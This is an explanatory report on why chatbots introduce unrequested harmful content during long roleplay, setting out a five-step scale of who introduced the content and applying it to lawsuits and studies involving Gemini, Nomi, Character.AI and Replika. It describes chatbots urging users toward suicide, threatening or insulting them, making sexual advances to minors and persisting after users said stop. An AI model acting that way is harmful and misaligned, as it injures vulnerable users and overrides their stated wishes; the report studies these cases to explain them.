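# Why chatbots produce harmful content nobody asked for during long roleplay

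## What counts as an unprompted harmful output?

Roleplay with a chatbot is interactive fiction in which a person and a language model take turns writing a scene, each speaking for a character. Some users report that in a long session the chatbot brought in self-harm, threats, abuse or sexual content that they had not requested. Strictly, an unprompted output is content that the user neither asked for nor hinted at, and cases vary widely in how closely they fit that definition. Each candidate explanation concerns something that could affect the chatbot's next line: instructions that the user cannot see, the stories in the training text, training that favoured approval or long sessions, the length of the conversation itself, and the effects of playing a character.

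### How a chatbot writes its next line

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. Those earlier tokens are the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a paragraph of dialogue takes a hundred or more draws.

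How much chance affects the next word depends on the text. After "Mary had a little", the example in CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, one word is far more likely than any other. The opening "Instead of turning left, she turned", from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Fiction often has several plausible continuations like this. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, guesses for a while, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. No object had been chosen at the start, unless the software lets the model keep hidden notes. Likewise, a threat that appears in the fortieth turn of a roleplay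 may not have been developing since the tenth.

Unprompted harmful replies also occur by chance because chatbots write so many replies. In *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a translated post on prompt design at Character.AI, Groeneveld writes that the company assembles billions of prompts a day for a platform where people chat with characters, most of them made by other users. At one billion replies a day, an output with a probability of one in a million would appear about a thousand times daily. Some users will therefore get a harmful reply they did nothing to prompt. We still need to explain why the model gave that reply the probability it did, and why some kinds of harmful reply are common.

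The probabilities come from two phases of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as practice in predicting how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations continue. After this phase, a model tends to continue a ghost story as a ghost story and a quarrel as a quarrel. In the second phase, post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model so that the replies they prefer become more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less probable. A harmful reply can still occur because the model still samples its replies from these probabilities.

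### What the model reads

In a roleplay, the user's latest message may be a small fraction of the context. Most of the rest falls under four headings:

- The system prompt holds instructions from the company that runs the product, such as the rules and tone of the conversation.
- The character definition tells the model which character to play, by means of a description, a greeting and sample dialogue. Often another user wrote it.
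- Stored memories carry details over from earlier sessions. OpenAI, for instance, lets ChatGPT use both memories that the user has saved and information from past conversations.
- Earlier turns are the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own lines.

Real products add to this. Groeneveld's list for Character.AI also includes attributes of the user, the type of chat and any experiments the company is running. SillyTavern is a program that people use to set up their own roleplays. Its *Prompts* describes final instructions that the program can insert after the user's message without showing them in the chat window. These usually influence the model more than the opening instructions do.

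On Character.AI, anyone creating a character must supply a name and a greeting, and can add up to 32,000 characters of further instructions, which they can keep private. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, tested whether the model receives everything the creator enters. They made 40 copies of one character, wrote its age in a single text field of each, and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one declined to answer, so every field they tried evidently reaches the model, even the tagline, which is meant to help users find the character. They then put conflicting ages in different fields of another 50 copies. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more conflicting ages a copy contained, the more likely it was to give an age that was in none of its fields. The context can therefore cause an output that does not appear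 in it.

Earlier turns strongly influence what the model writes. SillyTavern's documentation compares the message history to a style guide and warns that a new system prompt does little to a chat that already has a history. Shanahan and colleagues write that the conversation also extends or overwrites the model's short initial description of the character, so a user can steer the role "deliberately or unwittingly". Parts of the character's definition may also drop out. According to SillyTavern's *Character Design*, the program sends the character's description with every request but, by default, keeps the sample dialogue only until the chat fills the available space.

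Some influences on a chatbot's reply never appear in the context. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for people who write characters, lists four things that shape a reply: the character's attributes, the user's description of themselves, the current conversation, and training from conversations, for example through star ratings. Even a complete transcript would not include the ratings.

These ingredients matter most in a companion app, a product built for continuing relationships or roleplay with AI characters. Character.AI is one example, and Replika, where each user shapes a single companion, is another. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT mainly for tasks like solving problems, writing code or looking things up. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the technical difference is the persona, the character a model is acting as at a given moment. A general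 assistant has a default persona, the helpful assistant. A companion app has to keep some other persona, including its goals and beliefs, consistent throughout the conversation. Developers can build the persona in through post-training, but that takes a lot of data and computation, and platforms with user-made characters write it into the context instead. Many people also roleplay with general assistants, so the two categories overlap in practice.

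### Which outputs are harmful

Harmful outputs in roleplay fall into four broad kinds. Encouragement of self-harm means lines that urge users to hurt themselves or present doing so as romantic or sensible. Encouragement of other damaging habits, such as heavy drinking, is closely related. Threats and abuse include intimidation, humiliation and controlling behaviour towards the user. Unwanted sexual content means advances, pressure or explicit description that the user did not welcome; if the user is a child, such content counts whatever the child wrote. Disturbing imagery is gore, cruelty or horror that nothing in the scene gave reason to expect. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI's maker alleges unwanted sexual advances and chatbots that encourage or trivialise self-harm, substance abuse and violence.

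The same material can be what an adult user wants. Someone who picks a mafia boss character and is then threatened, for example, has got what they chose. Kieserman and colleagues read the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and found violence or abuse in 22 per cent of them, against 12 per cent in a random sample of 1,000. More often than not, the character was violent towards the user. The descriptions show what creators wanted from their characters, not what the chatbots went on to write, but the gap between the two samples suggests demand for such content. The researchers also found far more frustration on Reddit over too little sexual content than over too much.

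In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) explain that a novel's text is fixed, whereas a chatbot's text responds to the reader, so reader and chatbot together determine what is true in the story. In their example, a woman had ChatGPT play a possessive boyfriend, and the chatbot added that he had two other lovers, building on a fantasy she had told it about. Many users want such additions. Kieserman and colleagues quote one who enjoys not knowing what the chatbot will write, and another who complains that a favourite character no longer "takes any initiative".

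A roleplay partner that contributed nothing unrequested would be of little use, so unrequested content is a problem only when it is harmful and the user did not choose it. Dark fiction that users choose may also hurt people, which is a large part of what worries Voinea and colleagues, but it is fairly easy to explain why a chatbot produces it.

### Five steps from unprompted to requested

The scale below sorts harmful outputs by how far the context explains them. In an invented example, a user is chatting with Tomas, who keeps a mountain inn, and the chatbot has Tomas say, "Leave tonight and you'll be sorry." Each step of the scale puts this same remark in a different context.

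1. Nothing in the context points to the content. The character definition makes Tomas a cheerful man, the user has asked for his soup recipe, and the threat arrives somewhere between the onions and the thyme.
2. The user gave a cue but no request. The user mentions that they ought to set off before dark and that Tomas will miss them. Now there is talk of leaving for the threat to attach itself to, though nobody wanted one.
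3. The user set a scene and the chatbot escalated it. The user has written a quarrel over the bill. Some anger from Tomas is in order, but the threat goes further than anything the user wrote.
4. Someone other than the user gave the instruction. The user has talked only about soup. The character definition, which the user cannot see, describes Tomas as a man who frightens his guests into staying.
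5. The user asked. The user writes that Tomas should now threaten them, and the chatbot obliges.

The steps follow the order of the context and don't measure the user's innocence. The user in the version with the hidden description did nothing more than the user in the first version, and the two chats could look identical on screen, so a character definition can mislead an observer. More than one step can apply. If a chat has both a hidden description and a quarrel over the bill, it is better to record both than to force a choice.

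Real examples are seldom as clear as the Tomas one. A participant in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) gave the example of a young user who casually mentions wanting to draw and is suddenly in the companion's arms. That looks like step 1. A Character.AI user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues paid a character one compliment and immediately got a marriage proposal, which looks like step 2. But a line in the character definition could move either example to step 4, and the anecdotes alone can't rule that out.

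The scale also separates initiation, where the chatbot introduces harmful content first, from compliance, where it goes along with a user who did. People often confuse the two. A threat that comes out of nowhere or after a mere cue is initiation, while a threat the user requested is compliance. The quarrel over the bill has elements of both, since the user started the hostility but the chatbot made the first threat. In the case with the hidden description, the chatbot initiates from the user's point of view, even though the model is following someone's instructions.

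Much of the evidence on harmful AI companions concerns chatbots going along with something the user introduced. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. One of them disclosed drinking every night to manage flashbacks, and Replika offered to help "keep this going". The reply is harmful, but the user brought up the drinking. Among the scenarios run with every simulated user, risky sexual roleplay had the highest rate of harmful replies, 48.6 per cent, but the scenario itself supplies the sexual theme. The category "Risky and Dark Roleplay" in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) likewise includes real chats in which the user provokes and insults the chatbot. Figures like these don't measure how often a chatbot introduces harmful content unprompted.

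The likely causes of a harmful output depend on which step the case belongs to. If nothing in the context points to a threat, the cause may be the probabilities the model learned in training, an unlucky draw, or some property of the context other than its subject matter, such as its length. If a small cue produced a large reaction, romances and thrillers in the training text are an obvious candidate for why it had so much influence, and so is post-training that rewarded intensity. If the model escalated a user's own scene, the cause may lie in the earlier turns, because every heated line makes another a more plausible continuation, or in a reward for keeping people in the chat. If the output followed someone else's instruction, the task is mostly to find and read that instruction, and whoever wrote it can remove it. If the user asked for the content, the remaining question is why the safeguards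 let the request through.

In any long session, once the software generates a threat like Tomas's, that threat stays in the context and sets a precedent for the next one, even if the user changes the subject. This is why SillyTavern's documentation tells users to regenerate or edit out a reply they dislike rather than carry on past it. Ten turns later, a session that began with an unprompted threat can look like a dark story that both sides were writing. The move into harmful content therefore has to be traced to the first harmful line, and an excerpt that begins after that line can't show who started it.

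## Which cases have been reported, and who introduced the harmful content?

Only one of the best-known cases has a full public transcript that readers can search for the first harmful line. The others became known through lawsuits and news reports, which reproduce a few turns from weeks or months of chat. Complaints about unrequested content predate all of these cases. Players of the text game AI Dungeon ran into sexual scenes, Replika users objected to unwanted advances, and in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a journalist. The cases that courts and newspapers have examined most closely became public from late 2024 onwards, and they differ a good deal in what the user had written first.

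### A homework session with Gemini

In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan used Gemini, Google's general assistant, for coursework on ageing. He asked about retirement incomes and the abuse of elderly people, and after roughly twenty prompts he pasted in a true-or-false question about children who live with their grandparents. Gemini replied that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." A link to the conversation circulated online, so readers could check what he had typed.

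Nobody had given Gemini a character to play or a story to continue, and the session was fairly short, so this kind of output can occur without a fictional frame or months of history. The closest thing to a cue was the coursework. A discussion of elder abuse touches on contempt for people who have become dependent, and the reply reads rather like that contempt directed at the student. This connection is only conjecture, and a cue that remote hardly differs from having none. The case therefore belongs at step 1 of the scale, where nothing in the context points to the content.

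Some readers suspected that the student had slipped in a hidden instruction. The visible turns contain none, but a shared page doesn't show the system prompt. Google did not dispute the transcript. It called the reply nonsensical, accepted that it broke the company's policies and said it had acted to prevent similar outputs. The reply made no sense as an answer to the question, but it was fluent and coherent, and Google did not explain why the model gave it any appreciable probability.

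### A murder plot on Nomi

In February 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old man who had spent months talking to "Erin", a romantic partner he had created on the companion app Nomi. According to Harrison Dupré's *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, Nowatzki told Erin and a second chatbot character that they were in a love triangle with him and that the second character had killed Erin. Erin kept writing to him from the afterlife. Then she urged him to kill himself so that they could be together, suggested methods, and pressed him when he expressed doubt.

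Nowatzki was not at risk. He describes himself as a "chatbot spelunker" and has a podcast about the absurd scenarios he can push chatbots into. Harrison Dupré remarks that he seems to have introduced the violence himself. That is right about the killing, but its victim was a fictional character, and the chatbot extended the theme of death to Nowatzki himself. This was a small change to the story, because a dead lover who calls the living one to follow is a very old plot. The case is step 3, because the user set a dark scene and the chatbot escalated it.

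Nowatzki wondered whether his peculiar story was to blame, so he tried again with a new companion. This time he kept the default settings and left out the murder, but he told the companion he was having suicidal thoughts. According to MIT Technology Review, it encouraged suicide within a few messages. He had also switched on a feature that lets companions message users first, and the next day he found two more messages encouraging him to kill himself.

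Those two messages arrived without any new message from him, but he had raised the subject the day before, and the model could still draw on it. The scale concerns the content of a message, not when it was sent, so the second companion also belongs at step 3. The comparison is informal, with one chat on each side, but it suggests that the strange plot was unnecessary once the user had mentioned suicide.

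Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI, the company behind Nomi, to consider showing a suicide hotline notice when chats turned to suicide. The company declined and called such moderation "censorship". In a statement to MIT Technology Review, it argued that blocking words and refusing sensitive subjects also have severe consequences, and that it preferred to teach the AI to listen and care. The argument has some merit, since a person in distress may be worse off if the chatbot refuses to talk. But it addresses how a chatbot should respond when a user brings up suicide, and Erin had gone further by continuing to press a reluctant user.

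### The family suits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had used the app for about ten months, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's summary of her allegations in the state's own complaint, his parents noticed a sharp decline in his mental health within a month or two after he started using it. Garcia also alleges that he had highly sexual exchanges with the characters, that one of them encouraged him to be exclusive to it, and that he wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with it.

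The summary gives an order of events only for the discussion of suicide. Sewell "began to express suicidal thoughts", and the chatbot then "echoed" them. If that is right, the boy raised suicide first, and the alleged fault is in how the chatbot responded. "Echoed" could mean anything from clumsy sympathy to encouragement. It is less clear who introduced the sexual content. Garcia's account describes what the exchanges contained but not how they began, and Character.AI told reporters that the user had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit.

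Shortly before he died, Sewell told the character that he was coming home, and it welcomed him. To anyone who knows what happened next, the exchange reads as encouragement to die, but within the romance it could pass for a lover's return. The model could have connected it with suicide only if enough of his earlier talk was still in the context, and the published excerpts don't show how much was. On the available evidence, the suicidal content fits step 3.

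The company relied mostly on legal arguments in court. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court dockets on an app maker's website, reports that the defendants invoked the First Amendment against all the claims and denied that the app was a product under liability law. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and in October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again. The docket does not include the settlement terms.

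Two Texas families sued in December 2024. The mother of a 17-year-old boy with autism alleged that over several months the chatbots turned him against his parents and encouraged him to hurt himself. In one excerpt, a character told him that it used to injure itself when it was sad and that this had felt good for a moment. In another, after he complained that his parents limited his screen time, the chatbot replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents. The other mother alleged that the app had exposed her 11-year-old daughter to sexualised conversations.

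If the excerpts are representative, the chatbot came closer to introducing the harmful content itself in the boy's case than in Sewell's. A complaint about screen time invites sympathy or a joke at the parents' expense, but the chatbot brought up killing, so its remark belongs at step 2. The character's confession about hurting itself may also belong at step 2, or even step 1, but placing it would require the preceding turns. It is unclear from the allegation about the girl who began the sexual talk. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation and said it was developing a separate model for teenagers to make sensitive content less likely. According to Moen, the case ended in a joint dismissal on 21 October 2026 without a ruling on the merits.

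Another family claimed more directly that chatbots introduced the harmful content. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, and her parents sued in September 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a *60 Minutes* television report that between 10 and 20 chatbots started chats with her that were often sexually explicit. One allegedly described violent and abusive sexual acts. According to the same report, she mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app allegedly failed to alert anyone.

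So many characters behaving alike would be hard to explain as one unlucky response. A general tendency of the model or a user's preference for characters written as seducers would explain it equally well. The character definitions would help decide between these explanations, but Kentucky's account includes none. Character.AI declined an interview with *60 Minutes* and sent a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". The suit was among those dismissed in October 2026.

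### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel. His family's lawyers allege that within days the conversation came to resemble a romance. He died by suicide on 2 October. The Wall Street Journal's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself* reports that Gavalas's father, Joel, then found chat logs that fill 2,000 printed pages. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google for wrongful death and defective design. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

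According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that his task was to lead a war to free it from captivity. It also allegedly convinced him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service. It allegedly sent him on a mission near Miami International Airport and, when the mission failed, urged him to take his own life. In excerpts CBS News quoted, Gavalas writes that he is afraid of dying, and Gemini presents death as the way to join his "AI wife".

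By this account, the chatbot introduced the idea of suicide and the user resisted it. A Google spokesperson quoted by the AI Incident Database said that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy roleplay. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini is designed not to suggest self-harm, that it told Gavalas it was an AI, and that it referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also concedes that its models "are not perfect".

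The logs, as described in news reports, partly support each side. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed transcripts, found that Gavalas began by talking about problems with his wife and that Gemini responded with sympathy. NDTV reports that Gemini tried to intervene at least 12 times, but that Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back into a fictional narrative and Gemini often followed. Gemini also invented parts of the plot, casting him as a "spy" who was helping it find its way in the human world. At the peak, they exchanged more than 1,000 messages in a single day.

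If a user has stopped treating a story as fiction, their return to it after a crisis notice is a poor reason to say they requested the harmful content, even though returning helps keep the story going. Gavalas's family alleges that he had stopped treating it as fiction, saying that he was delusional and that Gemini deepened his delusions. The suicidal content belongs at step 2 if the complaint gives the order of events correctly and Gavalas had supplied little more than a romance, but at step 3 if he had already brought death or escape from the body into the fiction. The public excerpts aren't enough to tell which happened.

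The two sides also appear to disagree about the safeguards. The complaint, as quoted by CBS News, alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered". According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, it also alleges that the account received 38 "sensitive query" flags and that no intervention followed. Google points to the hotline referrals. These statements are partly consistent if Gemini kept including hotline numbers in its replies while no separate system stopped the chat or brought in a person. The alleged flags are still hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing detected the danger, and only Google's internal records could show what each flag meant.

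### The messages in the Kentucky complaint

Kentucky's suit concerns many users instead of one. When the state filed it in January 2026, it redacted the chat examples in the public version. In October the attorney general filed an unredacted version and shared it with Reuters, which described several of the messages in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users ...* (Horwitz, 2026). Kentucky alleges that the messages date from 2025, after the first family suits had drawn attention to the app.

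In one example, a user felt down about their appearance, and the chatbot insulted their body and recommended a dangerous way of losing weight. Another user said they were considering hurting themselves, and the chatbot encouraged them to take it further. In March 2025, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

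These examples differ in who introduced the harmful content. In the first, the user's unhappiness about their looks was a cue, but the insult and the advice came from the chatbot, so it fits step 2. In the second, the user had already raised self-harm, so the chatbot was largely complying, with some escalation, which fits step 3. The email includes only the chatbot's side, so the third example can't be classified without the preceding turns. The outburst could have followed an ordinary question, as one did for the student using Gemini, or a fight the user had started for fun.

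Horwitz notes that it is unclear how users obtained these replies. The choice of character matters as much as the missing turns. The Kentucky Attorney General also cites a journalist who posed as a 16-year-old and found a "pro-anorexia" chatbot on Character.AI, one of many with tens of thousands of interactions. It encouraged extreme dieting, as expected from its theme. If the chatbot that insulted the first user had a similar definition, or played a school bully, the example would move to step 4, where the instruction comes from someone other than the user.

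Oberoi (2026), a reporter, tried to reproduce the behaviour on the platform for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, but could not get similar replies. By then the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools, so the test is little evidence about the product of 2025. A short test would be weak evidence even without those changes. If one reply in a thousand were harmful in this way, someone who exchanged 200 messages with the chatbot would still see no harmful reply about four times out of five.

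Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the new filing. In January, the company responded to the suit by promising to keep defending "our technology and our commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). This general denial offers no alternative account of any particular chat.

### What a complaint's excerpts leave out

A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, and its lawyers choose the chat excerpts that help their case. At the stage the Florida case had reached, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the court had not tested whether the excerpts were accurate or complete. Moen found no ruling by late October 2026 holding a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

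Lawyers may also have little reason to show how a conversation began. The Florida judge allowed product claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", and pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. A family making such a claim needs to show that the design was unsafe, not who mentioned suicide first. The most useful excerpt is often the chatbot's most harmful reply, whatever came before it.

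Kentucky's argument about where the words came from concerns legal responsibility. A federal law known as Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for content that others post. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that this protection does not apply because harmful dialogue comes from the defendants' own system and training, "not from a user's independent expression". A court could accept this argument in full without determining whether the user or the chatbot introduced the harmful content, because even a reply that the user requested word for word would have come from the company's model.

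The companies, by contrast, have an interest in emphasizing the user's role. Google's reference to a fantasy roleplay and Character.AI's statement about rewritten replies both attribute some of the content to the user. Either account may be true, but the companies were also selecting from logs that outsiders could not read in full.

The choice of passages from Sewell Setzer's chat log can greatly change how the chatbot's character appears. His mother's lawyers quoted passages in which the character seemed to draw him towards death. The New York Times published another in which it responded to his suicidal thoughts by telling him not to talk like that. Both accounts can be genuine, because a chatbot's replies are sampled and the same character may discourage suicide one evening and romanticise it another. A reader who sees only one kind of passage will misjudge how the character usually behaved.

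Even a fair selection of turns leaves out the parts of the context that the user never sees and the replies that the user discarded. A user who regenerates a reply four times and keeps the fifth version has helped choose it, but the finished chat looks as if the chatbot wrote it on the first try.

Excerpts also don't show how often chatbots produce such messages. The Kentucky Attorney General cites an estimate that people spend more than two billion minutes a month chatting on Character.AI. A few dozen terrible messages could come from a fault that affects one chat in a hundred or one in ten million. Lawsuits overrepresent vulnerable users who had already talked about suicide, because families sue after a death or serious injury. A contented adult whose companion threatens them during a chat about cooking will probably never sue. For that reason alone, lawsuits are likely to contain many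 cases at step 3 and few at step 1, whatever the true proportions.

Full records would answer many of these questions, but the companies hold most of them. Plaintiffs usually obtain such records through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence. The family suits against Character.AI can no longer produce records this way because they were settled. The company also filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. It will keep operating while it looks for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

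Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records can be transferred to the buyer without new consent from the users. A sale on those terms would keep the logs together under a new owner. Deleting the logs would protect the users' privacy but make it impossible to find out how the chats in Kentucky's complaint began.

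More evidence is available in the Gavalas case because the family has its own copy of the conversation. Reading all 2,000 pages could show who first wrote about death, and whether Gavalas or Gemini introduced the romance and the spy story. The court would need Google's records to see the system prompt or explain the 38 flags.

### Where each case falls on the scale

When different people seem to have introduced different subjects in the same case, the table lists those subjects separately. Every placement except that of the student's homework session is based on excerpts or allegations, so a full log could change it.

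| Case | Product and kind of chat | Who introduced the harmful content | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's homework, 2024 | Gemini; about twenty prompts, no roleplay | Gemini, according to a public transcript | 1 |
| Nowatzki's first companion | Nomi; months of romance, then a murder plot | He wrote the murder; the chatbot turned to suicide | 3 |
| Nowatzki's second companion | Nomi; a short chat, then messages sent on the app's own schedule | He mentioned suicidal thoughts; the chatbot encouraged them | 3 |
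| Setzer: suicide | Character.AI; about ten months of romantic roleplay | Allegedly the user first, with the chatbot echoing him | 3 |
| Setzer: sexual content | The same chats | Disputed; the company says the user rewrote some replies | Cannot be placed |
| Texas boy: killing parents | Character.AI; several months | Allegedly the chatbot, after he complained about screen time | 2 |
| Texas boy: self-harm | The same period | Allegedly the chatbot; the lead-up is unclear | 1 or 2 |
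| Texas girl: sexual content | Character.AI; length unclear | Unclear | Cannot be placed |
| Peralta: sexual content | Character.AI; many characters | Allegedly the chatbots; their definitions are unknown | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Gavalas: suicide | Gemini; about two months of romance and spy fiction | Allegedly Gemini; Google points to a fantasy roleplay | 2 or 3 |
| Kentucky: insults and dieting | Character.AI; length and character unknown | Allegedly the chatbot, after the user expressed unhappiness | 2, or 4 if the character was written that way |
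| Kentucky: self-harm | Character.AI; length and character unknown | The user raised it; the chatbot allegedly encouraged it | 3 |
| Kentucky: email to the help centre | Character.AI; only the chatbot's lines survive | Unclear | Cannot be placed |

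## What do the records of real users show?

Lawsuits have made a few terrible conversations public. For a wider view, researchers have studied app reviews, screenshots on Reddit, interviews with long-term users and chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them. One team also recorded everything 102 people typed to their characters over a week. Some of these collections are very large, but most come from people who had something to report. Many of the records also start after somebody had already introduced the harmful content.

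### Unwanted advances on Replika

Complaints about sexual advances go back to Replika's release in 2017. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app posted on the US Google Play Store from September 2017 to October 2023. After dropping very short and very long reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to select 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, and human annotators confirmed 800 of them.

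The researchers coded what each reviewer described, sometimes under several headings:

- In 177 reviews (22.1 per cent), Replika carried on after the user had objected.
- In 106 (13.2 per cent), it sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked the user for photos.
- In 93 (11.6 per cent), a romantic or sexual approach led to an offer of a paid subscription.
- In 85 (10.6 per cent), it ignored a control, such as a downvote, the word "stop" or the type of relationship the user had selected.
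- In 79 (9.9 per cent), the advances came very early in the conversation.
- In 23 (2.9 per cent), a roleplay made the user uncomfortable.

Replika flirted with one reviewer who had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent it. It invited another to view blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message of their first conversation.

The early advances are the best evidence in these reviews that the chatbot started the flirting, because a user who has sent three or four messages has had little chance to give a cue. Reviews from users who wrote "no" several times show that the chatbot persisted with unwanted advances, but not that it made the first one.

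Another 317 reviews (39.6 per cent) were too vague to fit any pattern. The researchers had excluded reviews of more than 68 tokens to save money on labelling, which probably raised this share, because users are most likely to explain what came before when they write a long review.

The complaints never made up more than 2.97 per cent of a month's reviews. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked that December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. One passage of the paper gives the year of the peak as 2023, which is after its data end. Complaints fell once the company restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023. Users are unlikely to have changed how they flirted with each release, so the product probably caused some of the rise. A change in who used the app could also explain part of it. The company seems to have designed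 the blurred pictures that led to a subscription offer, which would put them at step 4 of the scale, where the instruction comes from someone other than the user.

These complaints also concern old technology. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, Replika began using GPT-2 to generate replies in March 2020, had access to GPT-3 for some months, and by August 2021 was running its own version of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. The reviews show that a companion app can make advances nobody asked for, but they are weak evidence of how often the apps of 2026 do so.

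The same complaint appears on Reddit. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of posts about romance with AI, classifies 665 posts, or 20.2 per cent, as being about risky or undesired behaviour by the chatbot. Many of these posters described unsolicited advances or abrupt turns to explicit content. Kieserman and colleagues found a small community of Character.AI users who were surprised or annoyed at how easily chatbots steered a scene towards sex. One posted a screenshot of a chatbot describing coercive sexual behaviour, with a warning to readers who might find it distressing.

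Plenty of Replika's users did want sexual content. *Me and My Bot* (2026) notes that many felt the removal of erotic roleplay as a loss, and the company restored the feature for some users about a month later. The app served both people who paid for erotic roleplay and people who wanted a friend, and its relationship settings did not reliably separate the two groups.

### Sorting screenshots by who began

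Screenshots are better evidence than reviews because they preserve some of the exchange. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of posts, ending in March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. Software extracted the text from the screenshots and identified the speaker by the position of each line, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

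Two researchers coded a random 2,000 of these by hand and found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 454, or 23 per cent. GPT-4o coded the rest, and the share across the whole collection was 29 per cent. The gap is too large to be sampling error, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more freely than the researchers did. Its agreement with them was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

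The 29 per cent also includes behaviour outside the four kinds of harm covered here. Nearly a fifth of the harmful excerpts contained false information, such as the claim that the French Open is a golf tournament. Another 13 per cent showed disregard for the user's feelings. The categories closest to ours are sexual misconduct (1,678 excerpts), physical aggression (825), verbal abuse (658) and self-harm or suicide (304). They add up to 3,465 excerpts, about a tenth of the collection.

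Zhang and colleagues also sorted the chatbot's behaviour into four roles, according to who began the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part.

| Role | Who begins | What the chatbot does | Example from Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Chatbot | Carries out the harmful behaviour itself | The user asks what it has learned about them, and it calls them a failure |
| Instigator | Chatbot | Encourages the behaviour or makes it seem normal | It enters the scene carrying beer and cocaine |
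| Facilitator | User | Joins in or offers help | The user wants to drink heavily, and it says it would be glad to help |
| Enabler | User | Approves, or lets the behaviour pass | The user voices suicidal thoughts, and it replies with enthusiasm |

The perpetrator and instigator roles correspond to the chatbot initiating harm, and the facilitator and enabler roles to it complying with the user. The examples show that Replika did both, but the researchers did not count the excerpts in each role, so we don't know the proportions.

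Even a count would depend on where each screenshot starts. In one excerpt, the user writes that they fall to the ground, and Replika responds by shooting them. A fall is a cue at most, so on this evidence the case belongs at step 2. If the user had set up a gunfight one screen earlier, the same lines would belong at step 3. In a popular challenge on the forum, members handed Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. A screenshot of only the result would look like initiation. Users choose what to crop and usually post because of the chatbot's shocking line, so screenshots probably make initiation look more common than it was.

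### What long-term users remember

Researchers can use interviews to ask what a user was doing before a chatbot produced a harmful line. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions in November 2025. The participants had between four months and five years of experience with products including Replika, Nomi, Kindroid, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Two researchers coded the transcripts, separating harm that had already happened from conditions that might lead to harm, such as emotional dependence.

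Eom and colleagues found that the most pervasive harm that had already happened was upsetting material, such as sex or violence, that participants said they had not started and did not want. One participant had been using a Nomi companion to work through their emotions for a couple of weeks when it began expressing a sexual fetish. They tried various fixes from Reddit, but none worked, and they deleted the companion after two or three weeks of this. Another participant reported having nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence in the middle of a conversation.

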